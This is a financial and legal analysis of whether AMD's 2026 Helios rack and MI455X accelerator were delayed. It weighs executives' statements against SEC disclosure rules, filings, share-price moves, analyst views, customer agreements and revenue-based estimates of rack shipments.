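A separate rule, Item 303, requires companies to report in their periodic filings any known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can enforce Item 303 even when investors can't sue. AMD (2026) filed its annual report on 4 February, the day after its results. The Next Platform based its argument on the results, but the argument applies better to the annual report, where AMD had a clear duty to report any delay it knew about.

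On 3 February, Lisa Su told investors that the chip was on track for a second-half launch and forecast significant volume in the fourth quarter. If she had known that mass production had moved to the second quarter of 2027, her claim about the launch could still have been literally true, since a few racks would come out in 2026. But it would have been a half-truth, because it left out what investors most needed to know. The Next Platform was therefore right that AMD could not lawfully have hidden a delay of that size if it had known about it.

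The word "known" matters because a claim under the rule is "scienter-based", as Magee, King and Bezner (2024) put it in *SCOTUS Narrows Application of Exchange Act Rule 10b-5(b) to Half-Truths*. This means the speaker must have intended to deceive or, in most courts, been reckless about the truth. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore good evidence that Su believed her schedule, but little evidence that it was realistic.

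### How far "on track" commits a company

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which AMD cites at the start of its annual report, gives forecasts extra protection. A company can defeat an investor's lawsuit over a forecast if it identified the statement as a forecast and attached meaningful warnings. It can also win if the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The protection does not apply to cases brought by the SEC.

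"On track" is partly a forecast and partly a description of the present. The federal appeals court that covers California, where AMD has its headquarters, considered the phrase in Wochos v. Tesla (2021). Tesla had told investors that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, and it missed that target badly. The court treated "on track" as restating the goal, so the phrase counted as a forecast, and the investors who sued lost.

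A similar lawsuit would have posed little risk to AMD if only a few racks had shipped by the end of December. Even Su's "significant volume" and Forrest Norrod's "high volume" were forecasts without a number. An investor would probably need internal evidence from February, such as a production plan that already scheduled the ramp for 2027.

Norrod took a greater legal risk when he described the present than when he made forecasts. On the New Street call, he denied any significant thermal issue and said that the silicon and the complete system were as ready as AMD had expected. If a test report from that month had shown racks overheating, his denial would have been false when he made it, and no warning about the future would have protected him. That legal risk is a reason to trust his denial about heat more than his forecast of volume.

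### What AMD wrote in its filings

AMD was more cautious in its annual report than its executives were on calls. The report gives no production date in its passages on Helios and the OpenAI agreement. AMD wrote only that it had "previewed" Helios and that MI450 chips would power OpenAI's first gigawatt. AMD's warnings about yields, production problems and delays were routine.

In a letter to shareholders written after the Meta agreement, AMD said it was on track to "begin production shipments in the second half of 2026". In its report for the quarter to 27 June, AMD (2026) expected Helios to "start shipping" in the second half of its fiscal year, which ends on 26 December. Both documents refer only to the start of shipments, so investors who wanted a commitment on volume had to rely on spoken remarks by Su and Norrod.

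AMD (2026) made a more informative change in its first-quarter report, filed on 6 May. It added a warning, absent from the matching passage of the annual report, that a shortage of other companies' parts could delay rack-scale systems even if AMD delivered its own products on time. AMD explained that these systems contain many such parts and need integration and qualification.

That is close to the situation SemiAnalysis described in July, in which good chips were held up by a rack that was hard to build. AMD may have added the warning because it had run into a particular shortage, or its lawyers may have been updating the document for a product that was about to ship. Either way, AMD had decided by early May that investors should know the rack's other parts were a separate risk.

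The second-quarter report also states that AMD licenses the Helios design to customers and their manufacturing partners, and does not make or sell finished racks. This limits The Next Platform's argument. AMD records a sale when its chips reach the rack builder, so a problem in the builder's factory reduces AMD's sales only if the builder postpones or cancels orders. AMD's duty to report known sales trends is therefore more likely to make it disclose a late chip than a late rack, and most of the trouble seems to have been with the rack.

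AMD's spending commitments are harder to explain away than its wording. Each filing gives the amount that AMD has unconditionally agreed to pay, mainly for wafers, substrates and other supplies:

| Date | Total commitments | Part due in the rest of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | $12.2 billion | $8.5 billion (the full year) |
| 28 March 2026 | $25.7 billion | $18.3 billion |
| 27 June 2026 | $30.3 billion | $17.4 billion |

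The total more than doubled in the quarter when the dispute broke out, and so did the part due in 2026, even though only nine months of that year remained. If AMD had privately expected its largest new product to slip into 2027, it would have had a reason to postpone some of those payments.

But the commitments support AMD's account only modestly. The figures cover all of AMD's products, as well as cloud services and software licences, and AMD reported that a shortage was driving up memory prices. Chips also take months to make, so AMD would have had to pay for many supplies in 2026 even if the ramp began in April 2027.

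### Three falls in the share price

AMD's shares first fell on a report of a delay on Friday 30 January, more than two weeks before SemiAnalysis published its February article. According to Yahoo Finance's *Analysts Remain Bullish on Advanced Micro Devices*, they dropped more than 6 per cent after SemiAnalysis reported that the MI450 series was behind schedule. Parameter, a less established news site, wrote that the shares fell by as much as 6 per cent and then recovered to a loss of about 3 per cent. It was probably describing the middle of the session, and the recovery may not have lasted.

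The annual report gives that day's closing price as $236.73 and the share count as 1.63 billion, which made AMD worth about $386 billion. If the shares closed 6 per cent down, the rumour cost shareholders roughly $25 billion in a day. A loss that large is further evidence that a delay would have been material.

The January date also weakens half of The Next Platform's conclusion. If SemiAnalysis's February sentence repeated a claim that was already circulating on 30 January, the supposed delay did not first arise after the results. When Su repeated AMD's schedule on 3 February, she would also have known that many investors had just sold shares over this question, so she had good reason to check before answering.

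The two likely remaining explanations are that SemiAnalysis was wrong, or that its sources saw real trouble that AMD's managers expected to overcome. But Parameter wrote only that SemiAnalysis had "reportedly suggested" a delay, so the January claim may have differed from the February one.

AMD's shares fell on 4 February despite Su's reassurance. King's *AMD plunges as disappointing forecast fails to calm investors* reports that it was their largest one-day fall in more than three years. The shares fell because AMD's forecast of about $9.8 billion in first-quarter sales disappointed investors. The stock-market commentary *Story Stocks* had listed the unchanged MI450 schedule among the main points of the results, so that news was easy to find.

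Reuters' *AI doubts resurface as AMD slides 7% premarket on soft sales outlook* (2026) also mentioned a worldwide sell-off in software shares that day. Any relief investors felt about the MI450 was too small to see among these other causes.

US stock exchanges were closed for a public holiday on 16 February, so investors could not trade on the new article until Tuesday 17 February. Roshan (2026), in *Why AMD stock slipped as much as 5% today*, reported that the shares fell by up to 5 per cent that day and were down about 2.5 per cent at midday. Roshan also wrote that engineers were working "to resolve technical issues", which SemiAnalysis had not reported. Some sellers may therefore have been reacting to a more specific story than the one SemiAnalysis published.

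A fall like this shows that investors took the report seriously, but not how likely they thought a delay was. Roughly, the fall equals the increase in the perceived chance of a delay multiplied by the value the company would lose if the delay happened. A 5 per cent fall fits both of these cases:

- 25 percentage points more likely × a 20 per cent loss of value = 5 per cent
- 50 percentage points more likely × a 10 per cent loss of value = 5 per cent

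Some people also sell because they expect others to sell, whatever they believe about the product. Most sellers on 17 February presumably knew no more about the factories than the one sentence SemiAnalysis had published, so their trades could spread that information quickly but not confirm it.

### What the bank analysts thought

Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo gave the most detailed rebuttal, though he was answering the January rumour, not the February article. According to Parameter, his team had looked for evidence of a delay and found none. He pointed out that AMD had already sent the finished design of its Venice server CPU to the factory and shipped samples of the chip. Venice uses the same N2 process as the MI455X. Rakers expected volume production of the MI450 series in the second half of 2026, with most shipments in the fourth quarter, and called the fall in AMD's share price a chance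 to buy.

The samples were good evidence that TSMC could make working AMD chips on N2, but they did not show what share of chips would work in volume production. Rakers's evidence also did not show whether there was a problem with the rack's cables or switch trays.

He also correctly predicted that AMD would confirm its schedule when it reported results the following week. That shows he understood AMD's position, but AMD repeating its own forecast is not independent evidence for that forecast.

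Other analysts focused on different questions, such as demand. On 26 January, four days before the first fall, Timothy Arcuri of UBS raised his share price target from $300 to $330 because of strong demand for the MI450 series. That demand did not make a delay less likely, although it would make one more expensive.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, who had recently begun covering AMD with a neutral rating and a $220 target, was more sceptical. Roshan quoted him as saying that AMD's accelerators looked "great on paper", but that large installations depended on how well the chips were connected and the whole system fitted together, where AMD "doesn't have a serious answer" to Nvidia. Luria added that AMD's reliance on other companies' networking equipment could complicate them.

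In the remarks Roshan reported, Luria made a general criticism of AMD and did not forecast a delay. But he identified the part of Helios that SemiAnalysis would blame in July, so his comments are more useful on this point than Rakers's evidence about N2.

In March, the consensus forecast among bank analysts still assumed volume production in 2026, not SemiAnalysis's date. Many analysts probably started from AMD's own guidance, so the consensus is better evidence that they believed AMD than that they had checked its schedule.

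## What was shipped between May and December 2026

On 5 May, AMD (2026) reported first-quarter revenue of $10.3 billion. Lisa Su did not expect the MI455X to add to revenue until the third quarter, but that month Wccftech reported her saying that AMD had begun sampling it. Customers therefore had at least a few working chips by the spring. SemiAnalysis had expected engineering samples only in the second half of the year, but its forecast was for the Helios rack, which holds 72 of the chips, and AMD can sample a chip long before the rack is ready. Sampling also uses too few chips to be evidence of yield.

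Helios systems were on display in June. This added little evidence, because Su had already shown a rack in January, and displaying a rack doesn't show that it works.

### "Full production" in July

The first claim that factories were making Helios for sale came with AMD's launch on 23 July. AMD wrote that the racks were "now in production", and The Straits Times reported that they were in "full production". "Full production" usually means that a factory is running at its planned rate. AMD can't have meant that, because it planned to ship the first racks at the end of September, and Su said in August that the ramp would be "just starting" then. The July announcement is good evidence of low-volume production, but not of any later stage.

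In performance figures from the same day, AMD compared the MI455X with the older MI355X, partly using measurements from running a DeepSeek model, so its laboratory had working chips. Its main sales claim, that Helios produces up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, still relied on estimates, although Meta had begun testing Helios racks by then.

AMD named two "infrastructure partners" for Helios, Sanmina and the Taiwanese server maker Wiwynn, as well as server brands such as HPE and Lenovo. It did not identify the builder of the first racks. A second builder would make AMD less dependent on one factory's workers, but both builders would need the same switches and retimers from Broadcom.

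Some coverage could have led readers to think customers were further ahead than they were. On 21 July, two months before AMD planned to ship racks, *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) mentioned "an early Microsoft deployment". Microsoft may have had a test system, as Meta did, or the phrase may refer to a planned deployment. Microsoft's return was good news for AMD, because Microsoft had not bought either of the two previous generations of AMD's accelerators.

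### The Anthropic agreement

On 22 July, AMD and Anthropic announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X chips in Helios racks. If each rack draws 250 kilowatts, the round figure used in the earlier OpenAI example, the deployment would be up to 8,000 racks containing 576,000 chips.

Only the first gigawatt of each of OpenAI's and Meta's agreements was for AMD's 2026 hardware, but Anthropic's whole agreement was for the MI455X. With it, AMD's largest customers had signed up for as many as four gigawatts of this generation, up from two, not counting Oracle's smaller order.

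The agreement shows strong demand for the chip but is weak evidence that AMD could make enough to meet it. The wording "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum, and AMD's launch announcement gave no date for Anthropic's first racks.

AMD also committed to invest $5 billion in its customer Anthropic (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). The investment equals about a sixth of the cost of two gigawatts, at the $15 billion per gigawatt implied by SemiAnalysis's description of the OpenAI and Meta warrants. In October, AMD bought $1 billion of new Meta shares. Three of the first five Helios customers therefore had a financial tie to AMD beyond their orders, which is a reason to give their praise of the system a little less weight.

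Shan and colleagues wrote that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's own serving software running on AMD hardware. Su told what seems to be the same story in November and said the hardware was the older MI355X, according to the translated transcript *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The work was not done on the MI455X, so it is not evidence about Helios, though it should make it easier for Anthropic to adopt that chip.

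### SemiAnalysis's reply

Two days after the launch, Shan and colleagues reported in SemiAnalysis that production of Helios was increasing slowly, which they attributed mainly to cables and weak electrical signals in the rack.

They and AMD both thought that factories were building Helios in July, but not in large numbers. They disagreed about whether the pace was a problem.

Shan and colleagues also described a software problem that could delay the first production tokens even if the racks arrived on time. The MI455X and the MI355X have different instruction sets, so AMD's programmers had to write and test separate low-level code for each chip, and they were already short of machines to test on. Nvidia's Rubin has nearly the same instruction set as the chip it replaces, so Nvidia's programmers could reuse more of their work.

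AMD wrote in its launch announcement that vLLM, PyTorch and other widely used programs already ran on the MI455X. That is compatible with SemiAnalysis's complaint, because a program that runs well can crash after the next update if nobody tests it every night. AMD's revised target for public nightly tests was October, around when the first customers were switching on their racks.

### Vera Rubin's head start

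Shan and colleagues predicted that Vera Rubin would deliver tokens at scale before Helios did. They predicted only the order, so they could be right even if Helios arrived on AMD's schedule.

In February, the investment bank Evercore thought that Vera Rubin might arrive three to six months ahead of Nvidia's schedule, which was the second half of 2026. That does not appear to have happened, at least in large numbers. On 25 July, Shan and colleagues still wrote about Rubin's large-scale output in the future tense. They reported that trouble with its memory had held production back, though the memory makers had solved the problem by then. A few racks could still have reached customers early.

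Competition from AMD contributed to that delay, because Nvidia had asked for faster HBM4 to catch up with the MI455X's memory bandwidth. Shan and colleagues thought the risk had been worth taking despite the lost time.

They did not estimate Rubin's lead in months. If it were as long as the three quarters that hurt the MI325X, AMD could lose many orders, because a customer with an empty building will usually fill it with whichever system it can get. A lead of a few weeks would do much less harm, especially when demand for both companies' chips exceeds supply.

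### The August results

On 4 August, AMD (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion. Data-centre revenue had more than doubled in a year, to about $6.7 billion, but it came from server CPUs and older accelerators, because AMD earned it before shipping any Helios racks. The results therefore could not settle whether the MI455X was delayed.

Su was more optimistic about 2027, suggesting that an estimate of about $30 billion for that year's accelerator sales was too conservative, according to Wang (2026) in *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*. That estimate averages $7.5 billion a quarter, more than AMD's whole data-centre business had just earned. However, her view is consistent with a ramp beginning in either October 2026 or April 2027, since both dates leave most of 2027 for deliveries. Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave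 And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, thought AMD might not be taking any market share from Nvidia in AI systems.

### The November results

On 3 November, AMD reported results for its third quarter, which ended on 26 September. Revenue was $13.377 billion, of which the data-centre business brought in $8.546 billion, 97 per cent more than a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). AMD attributed the data-centre growth to demand for its EPYC server CPUs and to the launch of the MI450 series.

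Su told analysts that AMD had started shipping the MI455X "in volume" during the quarter. She gave no number, but the revenue suggests a rough upper limit. Data-centre sales rose by about $1.8 billion from the second quarter to the third. If all of that came from the MI455X, at the $28,000 per chip implied by the consensus forecast from March, AMD sold:

- $1.8 billion ÷ $28,000 = about 64,000 chips
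- 64,000 ÷ 72 = enough for about 890 racks

The actual number was almost certainly much lower, because EPYC sales reached a record in the same quarter and AMD was also selling more of its older accelerators. If the MI455X accounted for a tenth of the rise, AMD sold about 6,400 chips, enough for 89 racks, and a company could call either this number or the higher one "volume".

Kovar quotes Su as saying that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had "brought their first Helios racks online quickly" and were running their latest models on them. AMD had planned to ship the first racks at the end of September, so the five companies had probably installed them within about six weeks of delivery. OpenAI had said in July that it would start in the fourth quarter, so it was on time.

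The five names may represent fewer than five users. Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will be the main user of the MI455X racks in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

In the translated transcript, Su said the Helios ramp was going to plan but still at an early stage. She expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as server makers began to ship systems. AMD forecast revenue of about $17 billion for that quarter, plus or minus 3 per cent. Analysts had expected about $16.2 billion, according to *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026) from 金融界, another Chinese financial site.

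This forecast deserves more trust than what AMD said in February. The fourth quarter began on 27 September and ends on 26 December, so 38 of its 91 days had already passed when AMD published it. AMD's managers knew what they had shipped in October and which orders were next, so they had to predict only the rest of the quarter. In February they were predicting a production ramp that was most of a year away.

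AMD also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from 56 per cent to about 55 per cent. The fall looks small, but the added revenue has to be noticeably less profitable to cause it:

- Third-quarter gross profit: 56 per cent of $13.377 billion = about $7.49 billion
- Fourth-quarter gross profit: 55 per cent of $17.0 billion = $9.35 billion
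- Margin on the added revenue: $1.86 billion ÷ $3.62 billion = about 51 per cent

Rounding could move the last figure by a few points. Jean Hu pointed out in February that margins tend to be lower early in a ramp, so this is what one would expect if much of the increase came from the MI455X.

东方财富网 reports that AMD's inventory had reached $11.5 billion, mainly to meet data-centre demand, and 金融界 adds that free cash flow fell 64 per cent from a year earlier, to $554 million. AMD may have been stocking up for a very large fourth quarter, or it may have had finished accelerators that rack builders were not ready to take, as would happen if the rack were the bottleneck. The inventory figure covers all of AMD's products, so it is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

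AMD was also trying to get more parts for 2027. Su visited Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and Wheatley reports that she came back planning a substantial increase in supply. A shortage of parts was apparently still limiting sales, since 东方财富网 reports that AMD's managers acknowledged they could not meet demand.

### Customers' tests and customers' work

Reuters was more cautious about Meta, one of the five customers. The Korean article *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cited the agency on 4 November as saying that Meta was testing early systems.

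Reuters and Su can both be right, because a rack has to be online before anyone can run a realistic test on it. Meta had been testing Helios since July, and a buyer planning a one-gigawatt installation has good reason to test for months. But the date of the first production tokens depends on what "workloads" means, since the word can cover benchmarks, a trial with copies of users' questions, a coding assistant for engineers or a public chatbot. Only the last two would generate production tokens.

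The coverage of AMD's results did not describe the other four customers as only testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were short of computing power and had a strong incentive to use any working rack, so at least one Helios rack was probably being used for more than testing by early November. Su's remarks don't prove this, and none of the five companies said in this coverage that it was using Helios to answer its users' questions.

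According to Wheatley, Meta announced in late October that its first "Helion" racks were running. Wheatley may have meant Helios, so the statement is weak evidence for either product. Helion is a separate AMD design built around the Venice server CPU. One version holds up to 144 CPUs and no accelerators, while another combines CPUs with Instinct GPUs. Su said in November that the first Helion systems would ship in the fourth quarter, so Meta could have received one in October.

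### How many racks the fourth quarter could hold

AMD has not published the number of Helios racks that it or its partners have shipped, but its revenue forecast allows a rough estimate. The forecast was $3.623 billion higher than third-quarter revenue. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, put the price of a rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. If Helios accounted for the whole increase, and AMD received the full price:

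- $3.623 billion ÷ $5.5 million = about 660 racks, or 47,000 chips
- $3.623 billion ÷ $5.0 million = about 725 racks, or 52,000 chips

AMD's margin of 3 per cent either way widens the range to between about 570 and 830 racks.

Both assumptions are wrong. Attributing the whole increase to Helios makes the estimate of racks too high, because AMD was also starting to sell Venice in quantity. Assuming that AMD receives the full price of a rack makes the estimate too low, because the builder charges for the cabinet, cables, cooling and assembly.

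 A forecast about the mix of sales limits the first error. 东方财富网 reports that AMD's data-centre AI sales would overtake its server CPU sales in the fourth quarter. If those two businesses make up the whole data-centre segment, and AMD's other segments stay level at about $4.8 billion, then:

- Third quarter: AI sales were below half of $8.55 billion, or $4.27 billion
- Fourth quarter: AI sales would be above half of $12.17 billion, or $6.08 billion
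- Increase in AI sales: at least $1.8 billion

So AI products would account for at least half of the increase. Some of that could come from older accelerators, but the MI455X was the one entering production.

A low estimate of AMD's income per rack is $2 million, which covers only the 72 accelerators at $28,000 each. That is low because AMD also sells the 18 CPUs and the network cards, and the March forecast behind the $28,000 may have been too low. The full rack price of $5.5 million is too high an estimate, for the reason already given. The table shows how many racks' worth of chips each combination implies.

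| Increase in Helios revenue | AMD earns $2 million per rack | AMD earns $5 million per rack | AMD earns $5.5 million per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | 900 | 360 | 330 |
| $3.6 billion | 1,800 | 725 | 660 |

The most likely values lie between the first two columns, which suggests enough chips for several hundred to well over a thousand racks. The figures measure only the increase over the third quarter, so they exclude any MI455X chips that AMD sold at the third-quarter rate. They would also understate MI455X sales if customers bought fewer MI355X chips while waiting for the new ones.

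AMD's revenue comes from selling chips to the builders, so none of these numbers is a count of finished racks. A builder short of good cables could hold chips for hundreds of racks in December and deliver few of those racks before the new year.

The quantities are modest compared with the customers' plans. At 250 kilowatts per rack, 660 to 725 racks would use 165 to 181 megawatts, about a sixth of a gigawatt. An estimate based on prices is somewhat higher and needs no assumption about power per rack. 金融界 values Meta's agreement at up to $60 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt if it covers all six gigawatts. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, $3.6 billion buys between a quarter and just over a third of a gigawatt.

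An analyst on the November call mentioned roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. Su replied that AMD had planned the ramp jointly with its customers and knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. Reaching 3 gigawatts would require AMD to deliver an average of 0.75 gigawatts a quarter, two to four and a half times the quarterly rate that the estimates above imply for the end of 2026.

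Su's revenue forecast also put most of the growth in 2027. AMD's reported revenue and its fourth-quarter forecast add up to about $52 billion for 2026. Su expected revenue to grow by more than 80 per cent in 2027, to at least $94 billion. She expected over 80 per cent of that total to come from data centres, an average of about $19 billion a quarter, compared with roughly $12 billion at the end of 2026.

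### Half-size chips and chips with less memory

A count of chips would also mislead unless it distinguished between the versions that AMD sells. According to Shan and colleagues, the half-size chip that Meta ordered also has shorter memory stacks, with eight layers instead of twelve. If each layer holds the usual 3 gigabytes, the chip has:

- 6 stacks × 8 layers × 3 gigabytes = 144 gigabytes

That is a third of the standard chip's memory. The table compares it with the standard chip and the MI450X, which AMD introduced on 12 November.

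| Chip | Computing silicon | Memory stacks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI455X | 8 compute dies | 12 | 432 GB |
| MI450X | Same core compute as the MI455X | 8 | 288 GB |
| Meta's custom version | 4 compute dies | 6 | 144 GB |

If AMD ships 72,000 chips and half are Meta's version, the shipment has as much computing silicon as 54,000 standard chips and as much memory as 48,000. A headline figure of 72,000 would overstate the computing power by a third. Gigawatts are a safer measure because a smaller chip should use less electricity, but a gigawatt of Meta's chips would still not be equivalent to a gigawatt of standard ones for running a large language model.

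HBM4 memory was scarce, and the newer MI450X could allow AMD to make more chips from the same supply. The stacks needed for 100,000 MI455X chips are enough for 150,000 MI450X chips. The MI450X came too late to affect the third-quarter results, but sales of the "MI450 series" in later quarters may include it. If they do, nobody outside AMD could work out the number of MI455X chips from the revenue.

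Meta's version also complicates the forecast about production tokens. Shan and colleagues wrote that Meta wanted the chip for its recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements each person sees. Such a system can serve a billion people without generating any text, so if Meta uses its custom racks this way, they will serve users without producing tokens.

Shan and colleagues thought the choice would hurt AMD because TBD Lab, a newer Meta group that works on language models, had no interest in the cut-down chip and would prefer Nvidia's Rubin. They expected Meta to buy far fewer AMD chips unless AMD persuaded it to take the standard version, but thought Meta might still change its plans. Coverage of the November results does not specify which version was in the racks Meta was testing.
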